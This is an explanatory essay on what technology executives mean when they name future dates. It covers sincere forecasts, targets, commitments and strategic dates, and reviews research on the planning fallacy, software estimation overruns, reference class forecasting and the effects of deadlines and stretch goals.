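# Sincere forecasts, motivational deadlines and strategic dates in technology leadership

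## What can a technology leader mean by naming a date?

Heads of technology companies regularly name dates for things that do not exist yet, such as a new phone, a factory, a self-driving car or an AI system that can do most human work. Employees, investors, customers, rival firms and governments plan around these dates, though some pass with nothing delivered. People need to know what kind of statement a date was before they can judge it, and the wording seldom makes this clear.

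Suppose a chief executive says, "We will ship by December." If she has looked at the state of the work and thinks it will be finished by then, she has given a sincere forecast. She is stating what she believes, and a listener could fairly ask how probable she thinks it is. If she wants the product in shops for the holidays and would have named December whatever her engineers had told her, she has set a target, a date by which someone wants a thing done, whether or not they expect it to be. If she has promised a customer a specified product by December, she has made a commitment.

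She might also privately expect the product in March but tell her staff December so that they hurry. December is then a motivational deadline, a target set earlier than the expected date to speed up the work. (A stretch goal is more extreme, so hard that present methods are unlikely to reach it.) Or she might pick December because a rival launches in January, or because the company is about to raise money. A date announced for its effect on investors, customers, rivals, recruits or governments is a strategic date.

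Her words are the same in each of these readings, but she means them to be taken differently. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this the "force" of an utterance. *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. An assertion expresses a belief and a promise expresses an intention, so they fail in different ways. Someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to come has still made a promise. Likewise, a chief executive who signs a delivery date she thinks is hopeless is still bound by it.

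### Estimates, targets and commitments

Software engineers know this ambiguity well, because managers often ask them for one thing and want another. In *Software Estimation: Demystifying the Black Art*, the engineer and author Steve McConnell distinguishes estimates, targets and commitments. An estimate is a forecast of how long a project will take or what it will cost. A target states a desirable business objective, such as having a version ready to demonstrate at a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver particular functions by a given date and to a stated standard of quality.

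McConnell also gives the example of functions that a company must finish by 1 July to comply with government regulations. The company may be unable to meet that date even though it is mandatory. A commitment can also differ from the estimate behind it. A firm that expects to finish in June can promise September to give itself three extra months, or promise March and hope to finish early.

In practice, people switch from one meaning to another in the middle of a conversation. In an interview with Software Engineering Radio, McConnell described a manager who asks staff to estimate when a job will be finished, hears 15 January, and from then on treats that date as a commitment. Often the manager had a date in mind before asking. If a chief executive then repeats 15 January on stage, a rough prediction becomes the company's public promise without anyone having lied.

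### What an overrun measures

In *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold examined whether the experts kept these meanings apart. They studied estimates of effort in hours of work, not calendar dates, but the same difficulty applies to dates. They checked whether each of three popular textbooks, eleven surveys of estimation practice and three papers of guidelines defined "estimate" and separated the most likely effort from the plan, the budget and the price quoted to the customer.

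None of the textbooks clearly defined "estimate" or kept estimates apart from other quantities. Of the eleven surveys, one defined the term, four plainly mixed estimates with other quantities, and six were too unclear for the reviewers to tell. Of the guideline papers, one defined the term and two kept the quantities apart. The only survey and the only guideline paper to pass both tests came from the reviewers' own earlier work, so a reader might discount those favorable results a little. The unfavorable results are harder to dismiss, since the reviewers quote the textbooks' vague definitions in full.

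The quantities serve different purposes. A most likely figure should be realistic, a plan should encourage efficient work, a budget should leave room for trouble, and a bid has to win the contract. Someone who doesn't know what a number was for learns very little by comparing it with the final result.

Grimstad and his co-authors logged 32 projects at a Norwegian software company over two years. They asked each time for the most likely effort but usually got something else. Six estimates were of most likely effort, and those projects overran by 11% on average. Seventeen were closer to a plan or a customer price, typically with a safety margin added, and those projects came in 8% under. The researchers could not classify the other nine. When they removed the margins, the projects that had come in under estimate showed an overrun of about 10%, similar to that of the first group. Six projects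 are too few to show much about how well the company estimated, but the comparison shows how a change in what the number stands for can turn an overrun into an underrun.

The same confusion once misled members of Norway's parliament. A 2003 survey of software projects had found that government projects exceeded their most likely effort by more than private ones did. The country's largest morning newspaper reported on its front page that overruns came to six billion kroner a year, and members of parliament cited the research as evidence of waste. But the survey had compared actual effort with what the suppliers thought most likely, not with budgets. A budget usually includes a margin above the most likely effort, so the overspending may have been much smaller than the newspaper's figure.

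An on-time delivery can also mislead. One author worked on a project whose customer refused to move the launch date, and changes to one system fell two weeks behind. The team still delivered every function on time and on budget by cutting the testing. McConnell's definition of a commitment includes a level of quality, so by that definition the team broke its commitment even though it met the date.

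Developers mean different things by their estimates, and some are unsure what they mean. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen asked 423 developers who had just estimated four programming tasks what kind of estimate they had given. For 37%, it was the effort needed if they met no major problems. Another 27% meant the most likely effort, 5% meant a figure they were as likely to exceed as not, and 9% meant one they were unlikely to exceed. The remaining 22% found the exact meaning hard to decide or rejected all the descriptions. Answers varied almost as much among the 166 developers who worked for a single company. An executive who collects dates from her teams and announces the latest one can therefore be sincere without knowing whether it is the most likely date or one that assumes no major problems.

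### One belief, several dates

In O'Reilly's *Software Estimation Tips*, McConnell advises asking anyone who offers a single date for its probability, which is never 100%. A person who does not know exactly when a project will end has, in effect, a range of possible end dates in mind, some more likely than others. This probability distribution is the real forecast, and any single date is one point picked from it.

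In *Time Predictions* (2018), Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen explain that these distributions nearly always have a long tail on the late side because no task can take less than zero time, while there is hardly any limit on how long one can take. They think a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the normal bell curve, suits most cases.

Suppose the chief executive's belief about her product has this shape, with a median of 24 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The median is the halfway point: she thinks the product as likely to take longer than 24 months as to take less. The log standard deviation sets the width. At 0.5, she gives about a two-thirds chance to a time between 15 and 40 months. The time that matches any given probability is 24 × e^(0.5z), where z is the point at which a standard bell curve reaches that probability (−1.28 for 10%, 0.84 for 80%).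 The most likely time, at the peak of the curve, is 24 × e^(−0.25). If she speaks at the end of November 2026, she could name any of these dates:

| What she names | Months away | Calendar date | Her own probability of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motivational deadline | about 13 | December 2027 | 10% |
| The most likely time (the mode) | about 19 | June 2028 | 31% |
| A median forecast | 24 | November 2028 | 50% |
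| A safe commitment | about 37 | December 2029 | 80% |

All four dates come from one honest belief. She can give the first to her engineers, the second to a journalist who wants her best guess, the third to her board and the fourth to a customer's lawyers. She could say "We will ship by December" to mean either the motivational deadline or the safe commitment, even though they are two years apart.

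A speaker who offers a "best guess" rarely says whether she means the mode or the median, which are five months apart in this case. On these numbers, she would deliver after the mode, the most likely date, about seven times in ten. An executive who judged her uncertainty perfectly and always announced the mode would therefore look like a chronic optimist to anyone who counted her late deliveries.

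Press coverage of AI forecasts has already confused the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems rapidly taking over AI development. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication that median had moved later, though the team still thought 2027 was close to the most likely year. Several newspapers later reported that the group had pushed its forecast back. The group objected, in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that they had compared its old modal year with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human experts across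 the board, did move from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but measuring from 2027 makes the change look bigger than it was.

NASA, the US space agency, deliberately takes two figures from one distribution. Its analysts calculate a joint confidence level, the probability that a project will finish within its cost and on schedule. NASA's *Funding Agency Baseline Commitment and Management Agreement Guidance* (2025) covers projects with a lifetime cost above $250 million. The project manager works to an internal agreement, normally set at no less than 50% confidence. Congress and the White House budget office get a separate commitment, normally at 70%, and officials above the project manager hold the reserve money that makes up the difference. According to *National Aeronautics and Space Administration’s Schedule Management Handbook*, a page from GAO, the auditor that works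 for Congress, managers must justify and document any level below 70%. For the invented product, on schedule alone, the two levels would fall at 24 and 31 months. This deceives nobody, because each date is given with its probability. A company that gave its staff one date and its customers another, without probabilities, might be doing the same thing, but an outsider could not tell.

### Sincerity and accuracy

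The same date can be a forecast, a commitment and a strategic date. A forecast expresses what the speaker believes, a commitment expresses what she has undertaken to do, and a strategic date is chosen for the effect she wants. For example, a chief executive can believe that a product will ship in December, promise that it will, and choose to announce the date on the morning of a rival's launch.

Economists have closely studied one statement of this mixed sort. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced that it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until "late 2014". *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two ways to interpret it. It could be "Delphic" guidance, named after the oracle, which forecasts a weak economy and the bank's usual response. Or it could be "Odyssean" guidance,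 named after Odysseus tied to the mast, which promises to hold rates down even after a recovery would normally call for a rise. Such a promise works by changing what people expect, and therefore what they do today, so it is both a commitment and an announcement made for effect.

One of the paper's authors regularly attended the meetings of the committee that issued the statement. A footnote concedes that it may be tempting just to ask him what the committee meant, but the paper uses only public information. In data from 1994 to 2007, professional forecasters lowered their unemployment forecasts when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly signalled higher rates. A policy change alone should have raised those forecasts, so the forecasters had apparently taken the signal as news of a stronger economy. This is good evidence of how they interpreted the Federal Reserve's statements in those years, but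 it doesn't show what the committee meant by "late 2014".

Knowing exactly what a speaker meant by a date would not show whether the date was any good. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams divides truthfulness into Sincerity, which is saying what one believes, and Accuracy, which is taking care over the evidence before believing it. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a speaker can have both and still say something false. For example, someone might shout that a bear is coming, on excellent evidence, when it is actually an enemy in a bear suit.

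The more common failure with dates is a sincere forecast that is too early. People subject to the planning fallacy expect their own project to run to plan even though they know that similar projects ran late. Suppose that products like the chief executive's take a median of 36 months, with the same relative spread. The commitment she thought had an 80% chance of holding then has about a 50% chance, and her motivational deadline has about a 2% chance, so she has misled her customers without meaning to.

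A strategic date can also come true. If she names December 2027 purely to unsettle a rival, without consulting any engineers, the product still has a one in ten chance of arriving by then under the original distribution. The announcement may even improve the odds. As Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen remark, predicting how long a job will take, unlike predicting the weather, can change how people do it. Whether the date is met is therefore only weak evidence of whether she believed it. An internal schedule from the same week, or a probability she stated at the time, would be better evidence. Measuring accuracy takes a series of outcomes, because products arrive late half the time even when the median forecasts are flawless.

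## Why do sincere forecasts of completion dates run late?

In 1957 the planners of the Sydney Opera House estimated that it would open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether the planners believed their first estimate, because promoters of public buildings sometimes lower their figures to win approval. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) mention the case in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* and then turn to essays, bicycle repairs and computer assignments. People have little reason to deceive anyone about when they will finish these tasks, but they still finish later than they predict.

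The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, attributed it to the information planners use. Planners more naturally take an "inside view", working out the steps of their own project and how long they should take, than an "outside view", based on how long similar projects took. But a plan contains only the steps its author can foresee. Suppose twenty independent mishaps could each delay a product, and each has a 5% chance of happening. The planner would be right to think any one of them unlikely, but there is about a 64% chance that at least one will happen.

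Most people have enough experience to correct their forecasts. Buehler and his co-authors suggest three reasons why people don't use it. Predicting directs their attention to the future, they find it hard to tell which past projects are similar, and they explain away earlier delays. For example, an academic who got nothing done last weekend blames a visit from the in-laws, and expects to finish everything this weekend because the in-laws are away.

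### Forecasts that people believed

For their first study, the researchers telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honors thesis and asked when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. The 33 students who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. The other four had still not finished two semesters after the call, so the gap for the whole group was wider. Only 29.7% of the 37 met their best estimate. The students also gave a date for the case in which "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and just 48.7% finished by then, about the share that would meet an accurate median forecast.

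Students who predicted longer times did tend to take longer, though. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. A biased forecast can therefore still be very informative. An adviser who knew that earlier students had taken about 1.6 times as long as they predicted could have improved these forecasts without knowing anything about the individual theses.

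The second study tested whether the students were only naming dates they hoped for, or trying to impress the caller. In it, 104 students each described tasks they meant to finish within a week, and the researchers told half of them that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. Knowing this made no difference to the bias. On average, the students felt 74% certain of meeting their predictions for academic tasks, and met 37% of them. These were sincere forecasts in the sense used in the previous section, but the probabilities the students attached to them were about twice as high as they should have been.

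The table compares the first four studies. The delay ratio is the actual completion time divided by the announced time, both counted from the announcement. Here the ratio uses group averages, which exclude tasks still unfinished when the records ended.

| Task in Buehler and colleagues' studies | Predicted days | Actual days | Delay ratio | Met their prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
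| Honors thesis (Study 1) | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.64 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
| Academic task (Study 2) | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.84 | 37.1% | 0.36 |
| Non-academic task (Study 2) | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.84 | 42.5% | 0.48 |
| School project (Study 3) | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.18 | 43.6% | 0.81 |
| Computer assignment, control group (Study 4) | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.24 | 29.3% | 0.60 |

The ratios range from 1.18 to 1.84 among students at similar stages of life, so no single multiplier would have fitted every task.

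In Study 3, 78 students said every thought aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On the 67 audible recordings, 71% of the thoughts were plans for getting the work done and 3% were about problems that might arise. Past successes accounted for 6% and past problems for 1%. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's account, but it doesn't prove that ignoring the past made the students late. Students who met their predictions did not mention past experience reliably more often than those who missed them, though so few students mentioned it that the comparison is weak.

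### Remembering earlier delays

If people finish later than they predict because they neglect past experience, reminding them of it should help. Study 4 tested this with 123 students, who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial lasting about an hour. The computer logged when they finished, without their knowledge. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual and described a plausible way that could happen.

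Recalling past experience hardly helped on its own. The students who only did this had just reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, and they were asked to keep this in mind, yet they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. The students who had to connect their past experience to the present task predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. Sixty percent of them met their prediction, compared with 29% of the control group.

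This removed the bias without making the forecasts more accurate. The typical error, ignoring its direction, was 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the control group. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of the students who were still too optimistic. The researchers also concede that writing any gloomy scenario, even one not based on experience, might have had the same effect. An unbiased forecast still helps someone who has to rely on a date, because the chance of lateness is closer to even.

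In Study 5, outside observers were no more accurate than the students doing the work. Another 123 students predicted when members of the control group would finish. All of them saw the prediction of the student they were judging, and some also saw that student's thoughts about the task, record with earlier assignments, or both. Nearly half of the observers referred to the past when they explained their forecasts, compared with 2% of the students doing the work, and they thought of possible problems about four times as often. But they overcorrected, predicting 8.5 days when the students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers' typical error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students.

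The observers erred partly because they relied on a history that looked accurate. The students remembered finishing past assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished this one much further ahead of its deadline. Past results help forecast a new task only when it resembles the old ones.

### How rewards change a forecast

The people in the studies so far had little to gain from finishing early. Executives usually do have something to gain, and *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) describes several experiments on people in that position. In one, Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) asked people when they would send in their tax forms. Those expecting a refund predicted a median of 27.6 days before the deadline and filed 15.2 days before it. Those not expecting one predicted 16.9 days and filed 12.9 days before. The people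 expecting refunds thus predicted they would file almost eleven days earlier than the others did, but filed only about two days earlier. They may also differ from other taxpayers in other ways, so the refund may not account for the whole difference.

The same researchers therefore ran an experiment with word puzzles. People offered money for speed underestimated their times by 9%, while people without the offer overestimated by 5%. Byram (1997) found a larger difference with paper folding. She randomly chose half of her 66 participants to earn up to $4 depending on how fast they folded. The paid group predicted 6.7 minutes on average and the others predicted 10.1, but both groups took 9.8.

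Byram paid participants for folding quickly, not for making optimistic predictions, so they gained nothing by exaggerating. Wanting to be fast probably made them believe they would be. An executive whose funding or bonus depends on an early launch could come to believe in an early date in the same way, without intending to deceive anyone.

Rewards sometimes also improve performance. MacDonald (1995), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, ran two experiments with word puzzles. In the second, people offered a cash prize for speed predicted shorter times and also finished faster. They were more likely to discount their practice times and expect to improve, whereas people offered a prize for accurate prediction more often averaged their past times. Paying for accuracy did not reliably reduce the optimistic bias. In the first experiment it increased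 the bias, largely because those people worked more slowly, but the second experiment did not repeat that result.

A model by Brunnermeier and his co-authors explains why an honest person might stay optimistic. Suppose someone has two periods of work, and each brings 12 hours. Each extra hour she works in a period is more unpleasant than the last, so the best schedule spreads the work evenly. But she enjoys looking forward to an easy second period. With accurate beliefs, she works 12 hours now and 12 later. In the simplest version of the model, she is happiest overall if she believes that the second period will bring only 4 hours. She then expects 16 hours in total, does 8 now, and has 16 left for later.

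In the model, a little optimism benefits the forecaster because the harm from uneven work grows with the square of her error, while the pleasure of expecting less work grows in proportion to it. A reward for speed makes the best belief more optimistic, and a reward for accuracy makes it less so. MacDonald's first experiment fits the prediction about accuracy badly. The model shows only that optimism could benefit the person who holds it, not that people form their beliefs this way.

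### Tasks that take less time than people expect

People often don't underestimate how long a task will take. According to a review reproduced by Brunnermeier and his co-authors, students in experiments by Burt and Kemp (1994) overestimated the time needed to buy a stamp by 174% and to sort a deck of cards by 245%, though each task took less than a minute. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that people tended to overestimate tasks of less than two minutes and underestimate longer ones, both when predicting how long they would take and when remembering how long they had taken.

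The match between memory and prediction suggests that people may consult the past but remember it wrongly, which would be a rival to Kahneman and Tversky's account. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) reports that experience with a task and the delay before estimating it affected memories and predictions in the same way. The underestimation also disappeared when the task was new to people, who had no false memory to rely on. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long a similar task had really taken them before they predicted the next one, and their predictions became more accurate. A company could do the same by keeping the original schedule of every project and reading it before setting the next date.

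Novelty does not always remove the bias. In another of Byram's experiments, people expected to take 48 minutes to assemble a computer stand, a task few people can have had much practice at, and took 76. Predicting a product launch also differs from predicting a short laboratory task. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the time someone spends working on a task from the date when it is finished. The date also depends on interruptions, competing work and procrastination, which have almost no chance to delay buying a stamp, and people seem to underestimate it more than the working time. Some AI progress has come sooner than forecast, but those forecasts were often about a whole field rather than the speaker's own project.

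### Software and IT projects

Professionals make the same mistake as students. MacDonald describes a 1970 study by Kidd in which engineers and technicians estimated how long planned overhauls of power-station equipment would take. Even the cautious end of their 95% confidence intervals was too optimistic.

Moløkken and Jørgensen's 2003 review of estimation surveys found that 60–80% of software projects ran over on effort or schedule, and that the average cost overrun was about 33%. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, had reported an average cost overrun of 89%. Grimstad and colleagues cite the review as evidence that estimation accuracy had barely improved in twenty years.

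An average can hide the worst outcomes. In 2011 Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in *Harvard Business Review* on 1,471 IT projects, which overran their budgets by 27% on average. One in six, however, overran its budget by an average of 200% and its schedule by almost 70%. Such a distribution is called fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. A manager who adds 27% to every budget will have too much for most projects and far too little for the few that could ruin the company.

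Replacing human judgment with a formula has not solved the problem. In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen reviewed fifteen studies that compared experts with formal estimation models. Five favored the experts, five favored the models and five found no difference. The results depended heavily on whether the model had been adjusted to the organization. Experts did better in all four experiments where it had not been.

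Jørgensen and his colleagues also doubt that overrun figures measure what people think they measure. Safety margins can turn an overrun into an underrun, as the previous section described, and changes to the product can also distort the figures. At the Norwegian company that Grimstad and his co-authors studied, several projects gained or lost more than 10% of their planned functions. One appeared to overrun by 50%, but the figure fell to 10% once the researchers allowed for the functions the team had added. Its estimators had been roughly right about the job they were asked to estimate. Someone waiting for the product would still have waited longer, so the adjustment matters more for judging the estimators than for predicting a delivery date.

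### Choosing the most optimistic plan

Companies often choose among several plans, and the choice can make forecasts run late even if the average planner has no bias. For example, five teams might each estimate a job that would take any of them 24 months. Their estimates are as likely to be too long as too short, and about two-thirds fall between 19 and 31 months. If the company picks the team with the earliest date, the winning estimate will typically be about 18 months, and the job will take a third longer than announced. With ten teams, the winning estimate falls to about 16.5 months, and the job takes nearly 50% longer than announced.

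All the teams in this example are honest, and as a group they are accurate. The delay comes from choosing the estimate that errs most on the early side. The same thing can happen when investors back the founder with the fastest plan, a customer takes the quickest bid, or a board approves the project with the earliest forecast revenue. The chosen founder can be completely sincere. She may even have been right to trust her methods, since nothing in her own work would show that four more cautious founders had been passed over.

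The effect shrinks if the teams differ in speed, because an early date is then partly a sign of a faster team. It also shrinks if the buyer cares more about quality or past reliability than about the date. But bidders who know that the earliest date wins have a reason to quote earlier dates than they expect to meet, which adds deliberate misstatement to honest error.

Selection cannot explain the late results in the student experiments, because the researchers followed everyone who made a prediction, not just the most optimistic. It may explain why overruns differ so much between industries and buyers. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the Project Management Institute, a professional association, examines two sets of projects. One showed "little or no planning fallacy" for either cost or duration, and its small delays hardly varied with project size. The article concludes that the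 way clients choose contractors and buy their services affects performance, and disputes the view that lateness results only from a mental bias. The punctual set shows that large organizations can avoid serious overruns, but one set cannot show how common that is.

### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a correction, later called reference class forecasting. MacDonald sets out its five steps. The chief executive from the previous section, for example, thinks her product will need 24 months.

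1. She chooses a reference class, a set of similar past projects. She might use every new device that her company and its closest rivals have launched in ten years.
2. She finds out how long they took. Suppose the average was 36 months.
3. She asks what makes her project different. Perhaps it reuses a chip that already works.
4. She judges how well information of this kind has predicted results before.
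5. She moves her first estimate toward the average of the class, and moves it further the less reliable her special information is.

In the last step, she calculates the corrected forecast as A + r(E − A), where A is the average for the class, E is her own estimate, and r is the correlation between estimates like hers and the eventual results. If such estimates have had no predictive value, r is 0 and she should forecast the class average of 36 months. If r is 0.5, she should forecast 30 months. If such estimates have been perfect, r is 1 and she can keep her estimate of 24 months.

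The formula corrects too little when everyone in the class is optimistic. In the thesis study, A was 55.5 days and r was 0.77. A student who made the average prediction of 33.9 days would get a corrected forecast of about 39, still more than two weeks early. The correlation measures how well predictions rank the students, and it can be high even if all of them are too optimistic. It is safer to collect the original forecasts as well as the results. If past teams also expected 24 months and took 36, then 36 is the better forecast for a project with an ordinary plan, however high the correlation.

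Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested this idea on personal projects. She asked people how much later they had finished past projects than they had predicted, rather than how close to a deadline they had finished. In her first two studies, with 322 participants, people said that on average they finished slightly later than predicted, but this awareness did not make their next predictions less optimistic. In four more studies, with 1,425 participants in total, she led people through reference class forecasting, which made predictions less biased in three of the four. Like Study 4 of Buehler and his co-authors, this suggests that people need a procedure that forces them to apply their record to the new project.

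Wiese and her co-authors cite tests on large construction projects as support for the method, but point out that forecasters can seldom identify comparable projects so easily. Roads and bridges have many predecessors, but the first mass-market device of its kind has no close match. Its maker has to choose between a broad class, such as all new consumer electronics, and a narrow one with three or four members. A maker who chooses the class after deciding on the date can get almost any forecast they like.

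Other remedies work on the plan itself. Splitting a task into smaller steps has reduced the bias in some experiments and had no effect in others, and a very detailed plan can even increase it. Asking people to list obstacles has had similarly mixed results. In four experiments, Wiese and colleagues found that people who planned backward, from the last step to the present, predicted later finishing times than those who planned forward. The fourth experiment also recorded when people finished, and the backward planners' predictions were less biased. Planning backward needs no reference class, so a team can do it even for a product nobody has built before.

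## Do stretch goals and tight deadlines speed up the work?

A leader who knows that projects run late can allow extra time when she sets a date, or she can set one so early that her staff have to hurry. Executives who choose early dates usually believe that people work harder when a goal is difficult, and that a team will use up any spare time it has.

### The case for early dates

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham are the best-known defenders of hard goals, and even their critics accept much of the evidence. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues agree in *Goals Gone Wild* (first published in 2009) that across hundreds of experiments, specific and challenging goals improved performance more than vague ones such as "do your best". A hard goal shows people how far they are from what someone expects of them, and they work harder and longer to close the gap. Locke and Latham go further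 and say that performance rises in a straight line with a goal's difficulty, provided that the person is committed to the goal, can reach it and has no conflicting goals.

The belief about spare time is known as Parkinson's law, after the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson, who wrote in *The Economist* in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available for it. He was making fun of the civil service and cited no experiment, but many managers take the idea seriously.

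Suppose the law held strictly, so that no team ever finished before its date. The chief executive from the earlier sections has a product that needs a median of 24 months, with a long tail of later outcomes. If she gave her staff the safe date of about 37 months, the product would take 39 months on average, because they would use all the time when things went well and overrun when things went badly. With a date of 24 months, the average would fall to 31 months, and with a date of 13 months, to between 27 and 28. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not giving a generous date. Moving the date from 24 months to 13 would shorten the average by only about three more months, and her staff would miss the 13-month date nine times in ten.

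Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Elon Musk* (2026) that schedules obey a "law of gas expansion". This is his version of Parkinson's law, and it means that a job given five years will take five years. He said he generally picks the most aggressive deadline he thinks he has a 50% chance of meeting, and so expects to be "late half the time". On that account, his deadlines are median forecasts that he also uses as targets, not motivational deadlines.

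A 50% deadline works this way only if the 50% applies to the whole product. If a product needs parts from five teams, and each team independently has a 50% chance of meeting the date, the product will be on time about once in 32 attempts.

Musk has also described his dates less flatteringly. At Tesla's 2018 shareholder meeting, an audience member asked whether to keep discounting things on "Elon time". According to Fortune (2018), he replied, "I think I do have an issue with time", and said he was trying to recalibrate his estimates. The two accounts are compatible, since someone can try to choose a date they have an even chance of meeting and misjudge which date that is. Only his record of meeting and missing dates can show whether he misjudges them in this way.

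Another explanation, which the investor Gene Munster gives in CleanTechnica's *Gene Munster* (2019), is that Musk misses expectations because he publicly sets the same targets for investors, suppliers, employees and customers. NASA, by contrast, gives its project managers one date and Congress a later one. If Munster is right, customers who treat a Tesla date as a commitment are relying on the target that Musk gives his engineers.

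It is hard to tell how much of the speed of Musk's companies comes from his deadlines. He told Patel that he also holds detailed engineering reviews every week, hears from each engineer without prepared presentations, and spends his time on whatever is holding the company back. A company that copied only the deadlines might benefit much less from them.

Google sets hard goals more openly. Its staff write "objectives and key results" and later score each result from 0 to 1. Its published guide, *Set goals with OKRs*, gives 0.6 to 0.7 as the ideal score and advises anyone who always reaches 1 to aim higher. Everyone therefore knows in advance that results will typically fall about 30% short of the goal. This makes sense for an amount, such as a number of new users, but works less well for a date, because nobody can use a product until it launches. A project planned for 12 months that was only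 70% complete by then would take about 17 months at the same pace.

### Experiments with deadlines

Most research on hard goals concerns how much people do, not when they finish. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) tested deadlines directly. About a hundred professionals in two sections of an executive course at MIT had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, students chose their own binding deadlines, with a penalty for each day late. Choosing the last day of the course for all three papers would have left them the most freedom, but most chose earlier dates, apparently because they expected to put the work off and wanted something to stop them. That section's grades were still about three points lower than those of the section with evenly spaced deadlines.

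The two sections may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also ran a randomized experiment. Sixty students had three weeks to proofread three texts, and were paid for each error they found and fined for each day they were late. Students with a deadline every week found the most errors and were the least late. Those with a single deadline at the end did worst on both, and those who set their own dates came in between.

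Everyone in the second experiment had the same three weeks, so the weekly deadlines helped by splitting up the time rather than shortening it. The deadlines also carried real penalties, and nobody had reason to think that the researchers secretly expected the work later. The experiment is therefore good evidence for intermediate deadlines, but it provides little evidence about a launch date that the leader herself does not believe.

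In *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) led some participants to predict that they would finish a task early and others to predict that they would finish later. Those who predicted an early finish did finish earlier if they could do the task in one sitting. On tasks that took several sessions, they started sooner, but the effect faded and they finished no earlier than the others.

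A product launch takes thousands of work sessions by many people, so on this evidence an early date would mostly make them start sooner. Interruptions and competing work could then use up the head start over the following months. Frequent intermediate deadlines might preserve more of it, as they did for the proofreaders, and Musk's weekly reviews may work similarly. But no experiment described here tested an early final date combined with frequent intermediate deadlines.

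### A simulated airline

Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, tested much harder goals on a task closer to running a company. Participants managed a start-up airline for ten simulated years, setting aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and breadth of service each quarter. The airline is difficult to expand because new employees take time to hire and train, and if the fleet grows faster than the trained staff, service gets worse and customers leave.

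In Study 1, 134 managers from an executive MBA program worked in 50 teams. Ten teams ran out of time and one made a data entry error, which left 39. In Study 2, 59 students each ran an airline alone and could earn up to $65 by meeting their goals. Everyone played the ten-year simulation three times, and the researchers compared profits in the third round. The simulation has no random events, so differences in profit came only from the players' decisions.

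The researchers based the goals on pilot tests in which people had simply done their best. The stretch goal was the 90th percentile of profit in those tests, and the moderate goal was the 50th. The researchers assigned the goals at random. The Study 2 goals in this table are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Profit over ten years, in $ millions | Study 1, moderate goal | Study 1, stretch goal | Study 2, moderate goal | Study 2, stretch goal |
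|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 60 | 315 | about 143 | about 820 |
| Median result | 112 | 6 | 138 | 185 |
| Mean result | 120 | 144 | 149 | 362 |
| Standard deviation (spread) | 113 | 219 | 115 | 527 |
| Risk-adjusted result | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

In Study 1, the median team with a stretch goal made $6 million, compared with $112 million for the median team with a moderate goal. The difference was not statistically significant. There were few teams and their results varied enormously, so a handful of them could move the median a long way. Judging by the published test statistic, a random team from one group was almost as likely as a random team from the other to earn more. In Study 2, the median was higher under the stretch goal, but again the difference was not significant.

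Stretch goals had a much clearer effect on the spread of results. In both studies, results varied significantly more, with a few very high profits and many low ones. Only 19% of the stretch teams in Study 1 and 13% of the stretch students in Study 2 reached their goal or came close.

The risk-adjusted result is the mean divided by the standard deviation, which investors call the Sharpe ratio. It was lower under stretch goals in both studies, but the difference was significant only in Study 2. The Sharpe ratio counts unusually large profits as risk, just as it does unusually large losses, and much of the spread here came from large profits. The stretch group had the higher average result in both studies, though these differences may be due to chance.

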